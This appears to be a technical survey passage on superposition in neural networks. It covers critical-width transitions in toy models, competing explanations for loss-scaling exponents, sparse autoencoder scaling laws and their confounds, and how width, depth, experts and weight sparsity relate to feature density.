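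In narrow networks, statistically identical features split into two groups, one with direction vectors of length around 1 and the other with vectors of length close to 0. As the width grew, the first group expanded until it included every feature. The researchers call this a phase transition from partial to full representation, and they call the width at which it happens the critical width.

The transition comes from a trade-off between two sources of loss. Let *Ē* be the average number of active features, so that each of the *n* features is active with probability *p* = *Ē*/*n*. Ignoring a feature adds about *p*⟨*v*²⟩ to the loss at any width, where ⟨*v*²⟩ is the average squared strength of an active feature.

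Representing a feature exposes it to interference with a variance of about *Ē*⟨*v*²⟩/*m*. Almost all features are inactive on any one input, so the network needs a bias negative enough to stop interference from producing false readings. The required bias is about √(2 ln(1/*p*)) times the typical size of the interference. The same bias makes the readings of active features too small. The network can compensate for this on average by scaling up its weights, but some error remains because active features vary in strength. If that variation has a variance of σ<sub>*v*</sub>², the remaining loss per feature is

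$$L_{\text{full}}\approx\frac{2\sigma_v^2\,\bar{E}^2}{n\,m}\,\ln\frac{n}{\bar{E}}$$

This cost falls as 1/*m*, so a wide enough network does better by representing every feature. Setting it equal to the cost of ignoring a feature gives the critical width, up to a constant factor:

$$m^*\;\sim\;\bar{E}\,\ln\frac{n}{\bar{E}}$$

With 10,000 features and 50 active, the right-hand side is about 265. Apart from the constant, the formula matches the lower limit on width that Elhage and colleagues derived from the theory of recovering sparse signals. Features therefore become recoverable at roughly the same width at which representing them all becomes worthwhile.

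| | Below the critical width | Above the critical width |
|---|---|---|
| Features represented | Some | All |
| Main source of loss | Ignored features | Interference |
| Loss as width increases | Falls slowly | Falls roughly as 1/*m* |
| Loss as more features are active at once | Rises roughly in proportion | Rises roughly with the square |
| Features per dimension as width increases | Rise, with a peak near the critical width | Fall |

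The last row bears on whether wider models have more superposition. Guo and colleagues found that the networks represented more features than they had dimensions both below and above the critical width. Below it, widening the network let it represent more features per dimension. Above it, the network already represented all 10,000 features, so widening it only spread them over more dimensions. The number of features per dimension can therefore rise and then fall as the width increases, even though the data stay the same.

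In a further test, some features occurred more often than others. The networks represented the rarest features last, so the critical width increased. Common features took up more of the dimensions and had less interference, which lowered the overall loss. This agrees with the earlier capacity calculations. The average overlap therefore hides differences between features, because a common feature can have almost no interference while rare ones still have a lot.

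Their basic approximation, which spreads all represented features evenly, did not predict this reduction in loss. They explained it with a correction that is accurate only when frequencies are nearly equal. One of their main examples uses frequencies proportional to *i*<sup>−0.2</sup>, a much flatter distribution than that of tokens, so their formulas may need changes to apply to language.

### Where language models might lie

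If tokens are the features, the measurements of the head suggest that language models represent all of them. But a model's vocabulary is fixed in advance, and every token in it is a possible prediction. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the head has about 98 tokens per dimension at a width of 512 and about 12 at 4,096. The number of tokens per dimension must therefore fall as the width grows, whatever happens to other features.

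Shi and colleagues object that the analysis did not measure the intermediate layers. The residual stream in those layers could carry features such as the subject of a document, the role of a word in its sentence or a fact about a person. Nobody knows how many such features there are, and a larger model may have more of them. Researchers also cannot infer this number from a loss that falls as 1/*m*, because the variance of the interference depends on how many features are active and hardly at all on how many the model represents.

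Other evidence suggests that models represent only some rare features. In the experiments described earlier, larger models learned invented tasks from less frequent examples than smaller models needed. Widening a model that already represented every useful feature would reduce interference but add no new features. Language models may therefore have passed the transition for common features but not for rare ones. If language contains an almost endless supply of rarer features, no practical width would be enough to represent them all, and the number of features per dimension could keep rising.

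The formula for the critical width shows how uncertain this is. If there are a million features and the unknown constant is 1, a model with a width of 512 would reach full representation if no more than about 50 features were active at once. For a width of 4,096, the limit would be about 550. Researchers don't have reliable values for the total number of features in a real model or the number active at once. Guo and colleagues suggest instead using the measured loss to estimate how many features language contains.

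Sarkar and Deka (2026) trained narrow models to imitate a larger language model. Below a critical width, the models' loss stopped improving at a level they attribute to discarded features. These models are closer to real language models than those in the toy experiments, but because they were trained to imitate an existing model, they may not behave like models trained from scratch.

### Other explanations for the same exponent

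Second, Shi and colleagues object that a matching exponent does not identify the cause. Several other mechanisms, including some without strong superposition, can produce an exponent of about 1.

The simplest alternative explanation is averaging. If a network uses *k* neurons for the same task and their errors are independent, averaging them divides the error variance by *k*. If *k* grows in proportion to the width *m*, this variance also falls as 1/*m*. Liu, Liu and Gore reply that averaging is the opposite of superposition, because it assumes many neurons for each task rather than too few neurons for all the features. That is a reason to prefer their explanation if language models have more features than dimensions. But a model could have many neurons for its most common tasks and too few for the rest, and the exponent would not show which of the two dominates the loss.

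Weak superposition could also explain the measured exponent of 0.91. If feature frequencies fell as *i*<sup>−1.91</sup>, the loss from dropped features would have that exponent. Liu, Liu and Gore can exclude this for tokens, whose frequencies fall more slowly, but not for features in the intermediate layers, whose frequencies nobody has measured.

Other theories trace the scaling of loss to the data in different ways:

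- In kernel theories, the network behaves like a linear model acting on a fixed set of features, and the strengths of those features follow a power law. Liu, Liu and Gore point out that these are features as the model sees them, not properties of the data themselves. An exponent of 2 in that power law would give the same 1/*m* scaling of the loss, so the two accounts might be compatible.
- In manifold theories, the data lie on a curved surface with *d* dimensions, and a larger network fits it in finer detail. The loss falls with an exponent of about 4/*d* in the number of parameters. Liu, Liu and Gore think that this does not seem to describe strong superposition, but they suggest that superposition could change the value of *d* that researchers measure in a model's activations.
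- Theories based on the statistics of language predict an exponent between 0.14 and 0.19 for the amount of training data. Liu and Gore report that this agrees with early training, whereas they find an exponent near 1/3 later on. They suggest that data determine the exponent while a model's predictions are still spread over many tokens, and that more general mechanisms take over once its predictions become confident.

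The toy model also differs from a language model in ways that could affect the argument. It has no transformer layers and only reproduces its input, while a language model predicts the next token. Liu, Liu and Gore respond that they are interested only in the loss caused by limited representation, and that replacing the ReLU with a softmax does not change the scaling in their theory. They acknowledge that they did not solve the toy model rigorously or study in detail why language models would be in the strong regime. They suspect sparsity is one reason, because predicting a token requires only a small part of the vocabulary. These replies make the mechanism plausible but don't show that interference causes most of the width-dependent loss in a trained transformer.

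Shi and colleagues propose testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when the width or the feature statistics change. One such test would train models of several widths on texts with different frequency distributions. If superposition is strong, the width exponent should stay near 1 unless the frequencies become very unequal, while the coefficient *c<sub>m</sub>* should change. The exponent should change with the distribution if the loss comes mainly from features that the model has not learned.

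## What sparse autoencoders show as the model they read gets larger

A sparse autoencoder might reveal how many features a model represents, which we can't get from the model's loss or a count of its dedicated neurons, because it searches a layer's activations for feature directions without needing a list of features or assuming that the directions lie along neurons' axes. If an autoencoder had exactly one latent for each feature, we could divide the number of latents by the number of dimensions to get the feature density. But researchers choose the number of latents before training, so they have to infer the number of features from how accurately autoencoders of different sizes reproduce the activations.

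### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a finished language model. Its encoder turns an activation vector *x* with *m* dimensions into *n* numbers, one for each latent, and *n* is usually much larger than *m*. Its decoder then rebuilds the vector from the active latents. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, keep only the *k* largest latents and set the rest to zero:

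$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b$$

Each column of the decoder matrix is one latent's direction, and training minimises the squared distance between *x* and its reconstruction. The limit of *k* active latents is essential because, if every latent could be active at once, *m* latents along any set of axes would reproduce every activation exactly, and researchers would learn nothing about features. Earlier autoencoders instead penalised the latents' total activity, which controls the number of active latents only indirectly. With a fixed *k*, researchers can impose the same sparsity on every model they study.

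Gao and colleagues divide the autoencoder's squared error by the error of always predicting the average activation. A result of 1 means the autoencoder does no better than this baseline, and 0 means it reproduces the activations perfectly.

### How the error falls as latents are added

In 2024, Gao and colleagues trained such autoencoders on the residual streams of GPT-2 small and of a series of models with GPT-4's architecture and training set-up, including GPT-4 itself. For GPT-4, the error at the end of training followed

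$$L(n,k)=A(k)\,n^{-a(k)}+B(k)$$

with

$$A=e^{-0.50}k^{0.26},\qquad a=0.017+0.042\ln k,\qquad B=e^{-1.32}k^{-0.085}$$

The first term shrinks as researchers add latents. The second is a floor that more latents don't remove. Putting two values of *k* into the formula gives:

| | *k* = 32 | *k* = 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent *a* | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Error with 10,000 latents | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Error with 100,000 latents | 0.43 | 0.31 |
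| Floor | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Increase in latents that halves the error above the floor | 71-fold | 16-fold |

Gao and colleagues did not expect a floor on reconstruction error, because a large enough autoencoder could in principle memorise every activation. They suspect that activations contain components with different amounts of structure, some of which may be close to noise.

### Larger language models need more latents

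They then held *k* at 32 and compared language models of different sizes. On larger models, autoencoders needed more latents to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as latents were added. The plot in the conference version, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2025), covers autoencoders with roughly 10,000 to 100,000 latents. The training compute of its language models ranges from a millionth of GPT-4's to the same amount as GPT-4's.

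The exponent is smaller for larger models, so the stricter the target error, the more latents a large model needs relative to a small one. Gao and colleagues don't list an exponent for each size, but they give about 0.26 for GPT-2 small and 0.16 for GPT-4 at *k* = 32. With these exponents, halving the error above the floor takes 14 times as many latents for GPT-2 small and 71 times as many for GPT-4.

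This comparison is rough because the paper doesn't give the *k* used for the GPT-2 figure. By the paper's formula, GPT-4's exponent would be 0.25 at *k* = 256, almost the same as GPT-2 small's. So the apparent disadvantage of larger models might shrink or disappear if *k* grew with the model.

We also can't infer a trend in feature density from this result, because Gao and colleagues don't report the widths of the models in the GPT-4 series, which we would need to calculate latents per dimension. Even with the widths, the trend would depend on the target error. For example, a large model might need twice as many latents per dimension as a small one at one target and five times as many at a stricter one.

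### Other reasons for needing more latents

The error depends on how many features are active at once, as well as on how many there are in total. Suppose an activation is the sum of *s* equally strong features at right angles, and each active latent matches one of them. With *k* active latents, the error is 1 − *k*/*s*. If *k* = 32, the error is 20% when 40 features are active and 60% when 80 are. The autoencoder can reduce this error by learning latents for combinations of features, but there are far more combinations than features. A model that uses more of its features at once would therefore need more latents even if it represented no more features in total.

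A similar difference may exist within a single model. Gao and colleagues found that later tokens in a text are harder to reconstruct, and they suspect that the residual stream carries more features at those tokens.

To the extent that activations resemble noise, a wider model will also look harder to reconstruct, even if it has no more features. Suppose the activations are random vectors with no features, and an autoencoder has 16,384 latents in random directions, only one of which can be active at a time. The best-matching latent captures about 3% of a vector's squared length in 512 dimensions, but only 0.4% in 4,096.

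Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders on random vectors with 768 dimensions and found an exponent of about 0.04. At that rate, halving the error would take over 30 million times as many latents. An autoencoder can therefore need an enormous number of latents even when the data has no structure to find, so a worse exponent in a larger model could mean that its activations contain more unstructured variation.

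### Curved features

An autoencoder's latents are straight directions, but models represent some properties along curves. For example, a model might place the days of the week around a circle, which takes up two dimensions but which most people would count as one feature. The number of latents an autoencoder needs to represent such a circle depends on the accuracy required. If one latent is active at a time, it needs about 8 evenly spaced latents to reduce the error to 5%, 18 for 1%, and 57 for 0.1%.

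For a curved surface with *D* intrinsic dimensions, the spacing between *n* latents shrinks roughly as *n*<sup>−1/*D*</sup>, so the squared error falls as *n*<sup>−2/*D*</sup>. That is *n*<sup>−2</sup> for a circle but only *n*<sup>−0.2</sup> for a ten-dimensional surface.

In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) studied 844 autoencoders from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection for its Gemma 2 models. They fitted a separate scaling law to each of the 68 layers across the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter models, and estimated each layer's intrinsic dimension (the number of directions in which its activations vary locally) and how curved its activations are. In both models, these measures predicted how quickly a layer's error falls with more latents, and they explained differences that depth alone did not.

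Intrinsic dimension and curvature vary together in real models, so Zaher and colleagues also trained autoencoders on 150 artificial surfaces where they could vary the two separately. Intrinsic dimension determined how quickly the error fell, and curvature determined how much error remained in the largest autoencoders. If the activations of larger language models have a higher intrinsic dimension, this could explain the worse exponents that Gao and colleagues found. But Zaher and colleagues compared layers within each model and did not test whether this explanation holds between models.

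Curved features can also use up latents that would otherwise go to new features. Suppose that the *i*th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to *i*<sup>−(1+α)</sup>, and that giving it *n<sub>i</sub>* latents reduces its error in proportion to *n<sub>i</sub>*<sup>−β</sup>. An extra latent should be worth the same wherever it goes, as in the earlier capacity calculations, which gives

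$$n_i\;\propto\; i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}$$

If α is smaller than β, the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to the number of latents. If α is larger than β, the most common features continue to take up a fixed share of all latents as the number of latents grows. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, a thousandfold increase in latents increases the number of features with at least one latent only about 250 times. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) describes this kind of case, where an autoencoder learns far fewer features than it has latents, but leaves open whether it occurs in autoencoders trained on real language models.

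### Counts that depend on the training

Training a very large autoencoder and counting only the latents it uses may not avoid these problems, because the count depends on the training method. Many latents in large autoencoders are "dead", meaning that they stop activating during training. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents were dead when they took no steps to prevent it. With a better initialisation and an extra loss term that revives dead latents, only 7% were dead in their largest autoencoder, which had 16 million latents. The number of living latents could therefore differ severalfold for the same language model.

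Keeping only the latents that are easy to interpret doesn't help much. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that automated scores do not distinguish a trained model from one with random weights. Splitting, described earlier, can also raise the count without any change in the language model.

Larger autoencoders also need more training data. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for the error to stop falling grows roughly as *n*<sup>0.6</sup> for GPT-2 small and *n*<sup>0.65</sup> for GPT-4. They could not train their largest autoencoder to that point. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) models how an autoencoder's size interacts with the diversity of its training activations, since repeated data add less than new data. Training every autoencoder on the same number of tokens may leave the larger ones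 less fully trained.

*Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry* (2025) compares autoencoders that different groups published for Pythia 70M, GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. It reports lower errors for larger language models, the opposite of what Gao and colleagues found. But the share of latents active at a time was over 100 times higher in the Gemma autoencoder than in the Pythia one, and the paper attributes the differences in error to sparsity.

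### An effective number of features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, propose a count that gives less weight to latents that are rarely or weakly active. They calculate each latent's share *p<sub>i</sub>* of the total activity over many inputs, and define the effective number of features as the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

$$F=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big),\qquad \psi=\frac{F}{N}$$

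Here *N* is the number of dimensions in the activations, and ψ above 1 indicates superposition. Four latents with equal shares of the activity give *F* = 4. If one has 70% and the others have 10% each, *F* is about 2.6.

In 100 toy models that represented 20 features in 5 dimensions, ψ calculated from an autoencoder correlated at 0.94 with ψ calculated from the toy model's weights. Bereska and colleagues also trained autoencoders of different sizes on networks that solve three simple tasks. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, *F* levelled off as the number of latents grew. With a weak penalty, it kept rising, which they attribute to splitting.

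They measured only one language model, Pythia 70M, so their results don't show a trend with model size. They report that 21,000 latents were active for one of its early MLP layers. They give the effective number of features as 5,600 in the text, but as about 10,000, or 20 times the number of neurons, in a figure caption. The factor of 20 implies about 500 neurons, which matches the 512 dimensions of the layer's output. But the layer has 2,048 neurons in the sense used here, so the ratio would be about 5 features per neuron, or less than 3 using the count of 5,600.

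Discounting rare latents would be a serious drawback when comparing model sizes, because larger models seem mainly to add rarer features, so *F* could leave out most of the growth in superposition. Suppose a small model has 1,000 equally active features, and a larger model has the same 1,000 plus 100,000 rare ones that together account for 1% of the activity. The larger model represents 101 times as many features, but *F* rises only from 1,000 to about 1,107. If the larger model is also twice as wide, ψ falls by almost half.

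Bereska and colleagues warn that *F* isn't a literal count of features and that comparisons are valid only between networks analysed with identical autoencoder settings. They leave models with billions of parameters to future work.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

Identical sparse autoencoder settings are hard to define for language models of different widths. If the number of latents stays the same, a wider model gets fewer latents per dimension. Researchers can instead fix the number of latents per dimension, but then they have chosen the ratio that the experiment is supposed to measure.

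*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses one of the more closely matched sets of autoencoders. They are trained on activations from the middle layer of four Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. By default, each autoencoder has four latents per dimension and trains on five million tokens from the same Wikipedia text. As the models get larger, the number of latents therefore rises from 2,048 to 16,384, while tokens per latent fall from about 2,400 to about 300. In one of Gao and colleagues' experiments, autoencoders with 2,048 to 65,536 latents needed between 0.6 and 7.9 billion tokens before their error stopped falling. The Pythia autoencoders may suit the study's purpose, but a difference in error between them could come from unfinished training.

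The Gemma Scope autoencoders that Zaher and colleagues used are also difficult to compare across models. At most layers, the collection has only two sizes per model: 16,000 and 65,000 latents for the smaller model, and 16,000 and 128,000 for the larger. The shared size of 16,000 gives about 7 latents per dimension in the smaller model and under 5 in the larger. Two sizes are too few to estimate both an exponent and a floor, and Zaher and colleagues fitted the two models separately.

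A better experiment would use several models from one family, trained on the same data, and compare their activations on the same text at the same relative depth. For each model, researchers would train autoencoders of one type with more and more latents until the error stopped falling. They would repeat the comparison at several values of *k*, because nobody knows how many features are active at once in each model.

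Researchers comparing models of different sizes would need a target that means the same thing for every model. Equal reconstruction error may not be enough, because the missing part could matter more to one model than to another. Gao and colleagues suggest replacing the residual stream with its reconstruction, measuring the resulting loss, and estimating how much compute it would take to train a model to that loss. When they did this with a 16-million-latent autoencoder, GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of its compute, so even that many latents missed information that GPT-4 uses.

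The experiment would also need artificial activations at each width, some made of noise and others built from a known number of features. If the measured density rose with width for artificial data whose true density was constant, researchers would know that the trend came from the method.

None of the studies discussed here meets all of these conditions, so they don't establish whether features per dimension rise or fall with model size. Gao and colleagues' finding is what we would expect if larger models represent more features, but it is weak evidence that larger models pack features more densely. Researchers now have better material for a direct test. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* uses transcoders, which predict an MLP layer's output through sparse latents, for four sizes of Gemma 3 from 1 to 27 billion parameters and four sizes of Qwen 3 from 1.7 to 14 billion. The Gemma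 3 transcoders come from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 collection.

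## Width, depth, experts and sparse weights as ways to grow

Most model families used to study superposition get wider and deeper together, so we can't tell which change causes a trend. There are at least four ways to double a model's neurons. Besides adding width or layers, one can add experts, the separate MLP blocks in a mixture-of-experts model, where a router chooses a few of them for each token. One can also widen a model while keeping its number of non-zero weights fixed. The table shows what each does to a transformer with a fixed number of neurons per dimension of width:

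| How the number of neurons doubles | Non-zero MLP weights | Non-zero weights per neuron | Neurons per dimension of the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double the width | ×4 | ×2 | ×1 |
| Double the layers | ×2 | ×1 | ×2 |
| Double the experts | ×2 | ×1 | ×2 |
| Double the width, keep the number of non-zero weights | ×1 | ×½ | ×1 |

A law based only on the total number of neurons, such as the one for Rosetta neurons, predicts the same result in all four cases.

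### Two pairs of Pythia models

The specifications in *Pythia* include two pairs of models that come close to separating width from depth:

| | 1B | 1.4B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 16 | 24 | 32 | 32 |
| Width | 2,048 | 2,048 | 2,560 | 4,096 |
| Total neurons | 131,072 | 196,608 | 327,680 | 524,288 |
| Parameters outside the embeddings | 0.81 billion | 1.21 billion | 2.52 billion | 6.44 billion |
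| Neurons per dimension of the residual stream | 64 | 96 | 128 | 128 |

From 1B to 1.4B the model gets deeper and has 1.5 times as many neurons, while from 2.8B to 6.9B it gets wider and has 1.6 times as many. Since the two steps are similar in size, counting dedicated neurons in all four models could show whether the kind of growth matters. With an exponent of 0.6, the Rosetta law predicts about 28% more recurring neurons in the first step and 33% more in the second. If the number instead rose by the full 50% when the model got deeper, but by much less than 60% when it got wider, the falling share of recurring neurons would be an effect of width.

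The difference should be clearer in the residual stream. Random directions overlap about 21% less in the 6.9B model than in the 2.8B model, but equally in the 1B and 1.4B models, whose streams have the same width. The 1.4B model also has 50% more neurons writing to its stream than the 1B model. If its extra layers add new features instead of refining existing ones, its stream should be more crowded than the 1B model's.

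Nobody appears to have published this comparison. Gurnee and colleagues probed all four models, but only as part of a trend across seven sizes. The closest result is from Yan and colleagues, who found suggestive evidence in the neurons' weights that the 1.4B model is more monosemantic than the 1B model.

The pairs are also not perfectly matched. The 1B model has 8 attention heads per layer, and the 1.4B model has 16. The larger model in each pair also has a lower learning rate. With one training run per model, chance could also explain a small difference.

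### Equal loss from different shapes

Another way to separate width from depth is to keep the number of parameters fixed and change the model's shape. Katta argues that such models pose a problem for the theory of superposition. Katta starts from a finding by Kaplan and others (2020) that a transformer's loss depends on its number of parameters but hardly on its shape. The ratio of width to depth can vary more than tenfold with little effect on the loss.

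Katta also assumes that two models with the same training data and the same loss learn the same features (universality), and that superposition within a layer is a complete theory of how models represent features.

Suppose that Model B is twice as wide as Model A but has a quarter of the layers. The number of parameters is roughly proportional to the number of layers times the square of the width, so the models are the same size. For simplicity, Katta takes the number of neurons per layer to equal the width:

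| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per layer | *d* | 2*d* |
| Layers | *L* | *L*/4 |
| Total neurons | *dL* | *dL*/2 |
| Features in the whole model | *F* | *F* |
| Features per layer | *F*/*L* | 4*F*/*L* |
| Features per neuron | *F*/(*dL*) | 2*F*/(*dL*) |

Model B must hold twice as many features per neuron. The lower limit on width given earlier implies that the number of features a layer can hold depends on how rare they are. Katta concludes that Model B's features would have to be rarer. But how often a feature occurs depends on the text, and both models learn from the same text. So either the models learn different features, or superposition within a layer is an incomplete theory.

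The weak point in Katta's argument is the assumption that models reach the limit. If Model A holds less than half the features per neuron that the limit allows, Model B can hold twice as many as Model A without exceeding it. Making a model *r* times as wide at a fixed size multiplies its features per neuron by *r* and its ratio of width to depth by *r*³, so a tenfold range of ratios requires only about a 2.2-fold range of features per neuron. The contradiction arises only if the narrowest model is already within about a factor of two of the limit, and nobody knows whether real models are that close.

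The argument also relies on counting each feature in only one layer, although the residual stream can carry a feature through many layers. If the stream had to hold all *F* features at once, Model A would have *F*/*d* features per dimension and Model B would have half as many, so the wider model would have less superposition by that count.

Katta speculates about two ways to keep universality. Features might be spread across neurons in several layers, but Model B has only half as many neurons in total, so the number of features would still have to grow faster than the number of neurons. Alternatively, the number of features in a layer might grow with the square of its number of neurons, which Katta thinks would need a new kind of compression.

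Adler and Shavit's limit on computed features, about *N*²/log *N* per layer, has roughly the second form. Its total over all layers is almost the same for Models A and B, but the limit on storing features of a given frequency still applies.

Dropping the assumption of universality would also resolve the conflict. Only a few per cent of neurons recurred across the copies of GPT-2 described earlier, but this does not rule out universality, because two models could represent the same features along different directions.

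The assumption of equal loss is also only approximate. Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion*, compared 30 transformers with 17 million to 7 billion parameters. A 64-layer model with 6.38 billion parameters had a loss 0.12 nats higher than a 32-layer model with 6.86 billion (nats are the units of loss when it is computed with natural logarithms). The deeper model is 7% smaller, but if loss falls with size as slowly as it does in Pythia, this explains only 0.01 to 0.02 nats of the difference. Models whose losses differ because of their shape may not have learned the same features.

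### An overlap measure for 152 model shapes

*The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* compares 152 shapes at twelve parameter budgets, from 0.3 million to 50 million. The researchers did not look for features in individual layers. They measured how the output of the whole network responds to small changes in its input. The matrix *J*(*x*), called the Jacobian, has one column for each input coordinate, containing the response of every output to that coordinate. From it they calculated

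$$G=\mathbb{E}_x\big[J(x)^{\top}J(x)\big],\qquad F=\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}G_{ij}^2}$$

(This *F* is unrelated to the number of features in Katta's argument.) The entry *G<sub>ij</sub>* is large if inputs *i* and *j* tend to move the output in the same or opposite directions. The researchers call this shared response "gradient superposition". But *F* also grows when the responses get stronger, even if they do not overlap.

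Small versions of the toy model, without the ReLU, show the difference between *F* and a count of features:

| Arrangement of two features | Features represented | *F* |
|---|---|---|
| At right angles | 2 | 1.4 |
| In opposite directions in one dimension | 2 | 4 |
| One kept, the other dropped | 1 | 1 |
| At right angles, with all outputs doubled | 2 | 5.7 |

The researchers normalise the language models' outputs, which reduces the effect of output size seen in the last row. They still describe *F* as "a functional observable rather than a count of semantic features". In their toy experiment, always predicting the average gave a slightly lower loss than the network trained on the most data. That prediction doesn't depend on the input, so its *F* is zero, and a low *F* can therefore mean that a network represents nothing.

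The language models were small transformers that read text one byte at a time. At each of the five largest budgets, from 10 to 50 million parameters, shapes with a lower loss also had a lower *F*, with correlations of at least 0.95. The correlations were weakly negative at 1 million parameters (−0.19) and 1.6 million (−0.06). Across the best shapes at all twelve budgets, loss and *F* fell together, but the number of parameters alone predicted the loss better than *F* did.

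The researchers propose that good shapes amplify errors less. They prove that in a linear regression with noisy data, fitting the noise adds the same expected amount to the prediction error and to *F*. Without noise, the relationship can reverse, because *F* rises as the model recovers more of the true signal. They have not separated signal from error in the language models, and they acknowledge that they would need an intervention to show a causal effect. The results connect a model's shape to how strongly and how similarly it responds to different inputs, but they don't show which shapes pack features more densely.

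Studies also disagree on the best shape. In these models, the best depth grew roughly as the number of parameters to the power 0.46, and the best width as the number of parameters to the power 0.27. Fahim and Karim found that width should grow much faster than depth, with width scaling as training compute to the power 0.34 and depth as training compute to the power 0.12. The first study used much smaller models with unusually small attention heads, so the disagreement could come from model size or training settings. But if the best shape depends on such details, a trend in superposition along one model family may not hold for another.

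### Adding experts

*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) extended Elhage and colleagues' toy model to networks with experts. Each expert compresses the input into its own small set of dimensions, and a router chooses which experts to use. Features in different experts do not share dimensions, so their directions cannot overlap.

One experiment gave 100 equally important features a total of 20 dimensions, either in a single dense network or divided among 4, 10 or 20 experts. Networks with more experts had fewer features per dimension. But greater superposition let the dense network represent more features, and it had a lower loss at every sparsity. The gap in loss narrowed as the number of experts increased.

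That experiment divides a fixed number of dimensions among the experts, whereas a growing model would gain experts without making each one smaller. Chaudhari and colleagues also tried adding experts of a constant size, in networks with only two or three features. Average loss fell as they added experts, and some of the experts had much less superposition than the dense network. The transitions between ignoring a feature, having it share a dimension and giving it its own dimension also became gradual instead of abrupt.

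Chaudhari and colleagues call a feature "monosemantic" if its direction overlaps little with those of other features, even if it does not lie along a neuron's axis. Their experiments therefore measure density and overlap, not the number of dedicated neurons. They also describe how to eliminate superposition by having one expert for every possible set of active features. With 100 features and five active at a time, this would take about 75 million experts.

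The main evidence on neurons in real language models comes from Herbst and colleagues. They found that the best single neuron in an expert often detected a concept almost as well as a larger group of neurons did, while single neurons in dense models did considerably worse. OLMoE-1B-7B, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token, did better than the dense OLMo-7B, so a larger total number of parameters can't explain its advantage. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6% of its experts for each token, also scored higher than Mixtral-8x7B, which uses 25%.

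This suggests that experts help a model have closely matching neurons for more concepts, but the test favours experts, and not only because they offer more candidate neurons. Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on the tokens that the router sent to it. If an expert receives 10% of all verbs and one of its neurons detects them all, that neuron can get a perfect score even though it misses 90% of the verbs in the text. On all tokens, its F1 would be 0.18.

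Routing can also change the share of test examples that contain the concept, which affects F1. Herbst and colleagues started with equal numbers of examples with and without each concept. But if 90% of the examples sent to an expert contain the concept, a probe that always predicts "yes" gets an F1 of 0.95, compared with 0.67 on balanced examples. Rebalancing each expert's examples would avoid this, and scoring neurons on all tokens would show how much of a concept each one covers.

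Whether a model with experts performs worse than a dense one depends on what the comparison holds fixed. In the toy experiment with equal total size, the dense network had the lower loss. But developers use experts because experts increase a model's total size without a matching increase in computation per token, and Herbst and colleagues matched most of their models by the number of parameters active for each token. On that basis, the model with cleaner neurons does not obviously perform worse, but it needs more memory. Herbst and colleagues do not report how many neurons are dedicated, and they expect some superposition to remain, possibly between experts as well as within them.

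### More neurons for the same number of weights

In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) tested whether extra neurons help when the number of non-zero weights stays the same. They trained a small network, replaced each neuron with several new ones, and divided the original neuron's inputs among them. They then removed the smallest weights until the network had as many non-zero weights as before, and continued training.

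In one task, the network had to decide whether at least one of eight groups had all four of its inputs true. With 8 neurons, it was right 78.7% of the time. With 16 neurons and the same number of non-zero weights, it was right 88.7% of the time when the inputs were divided at random and 99.4% when each group was kept together.

A random division helps because two groups can fully collide only in a neuron that receives all eight of their inputs. If each new neuron receives a random half of the inputs, the chance that it receives all eight is 1/2⁸. Since there are twice as many neurons, the expected number of full collisions falls 128-fold, while the number of neurons that receive all four inputs of a particular group falls only 8-fold.

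Feature capacity, as Scherlis and colleagues define it, also increased. The gains were generally larger when many groups had to share few neurons, as expected if superposition had been limiting the network. Kong and colleagues also found improvements in image classifiers, but left transformers to future work.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models at OpenAI, setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero. Doubling the width without adding non-zero weights halves the number of connections per neuron, so each neuron has fewer ways to combine unrelated features.

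Sparse weights also give the residual stream meaningful axes, because rotating the stream would make most of the zero weights non-zero. Its individual coordinates can therefore correspond to concepts, as neurons can.

The models learned to predict Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit, or set of neurons and other units, that could still do the task with everything else fixed at its average activation. These circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models with the same overall loss. In one model, the circuit for closing a string used one neuron that detected opening quotation marks and another that distinguished single from double quotation marks.

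Gao and colleagues studied size by widening the models without adding layers. With the number of non-zero weights fixed, wider models predicted code better and had smaller circuits. A wider model has more possible connections where those weights can be placed, so it can do everything the narrower one can and more.

The wider models' smaller circuits suggest that concepts share neurons less in these models, but the researchers did not count the neurons dedicated to a single concept at each width. Some units in their circuits responded to one concept across all the training text, while others did not. In harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several units that also had other functions. The researchers suggest that much wider models might remove this remaining overlap, or that a little superposition may always be useful. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*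 (2026) provides related evidence about weights rather than neurons, reporting understandable descriptions for up to 20–30% of the non-zero weights that matter most to the loss, compared with 0–3% in dense models.

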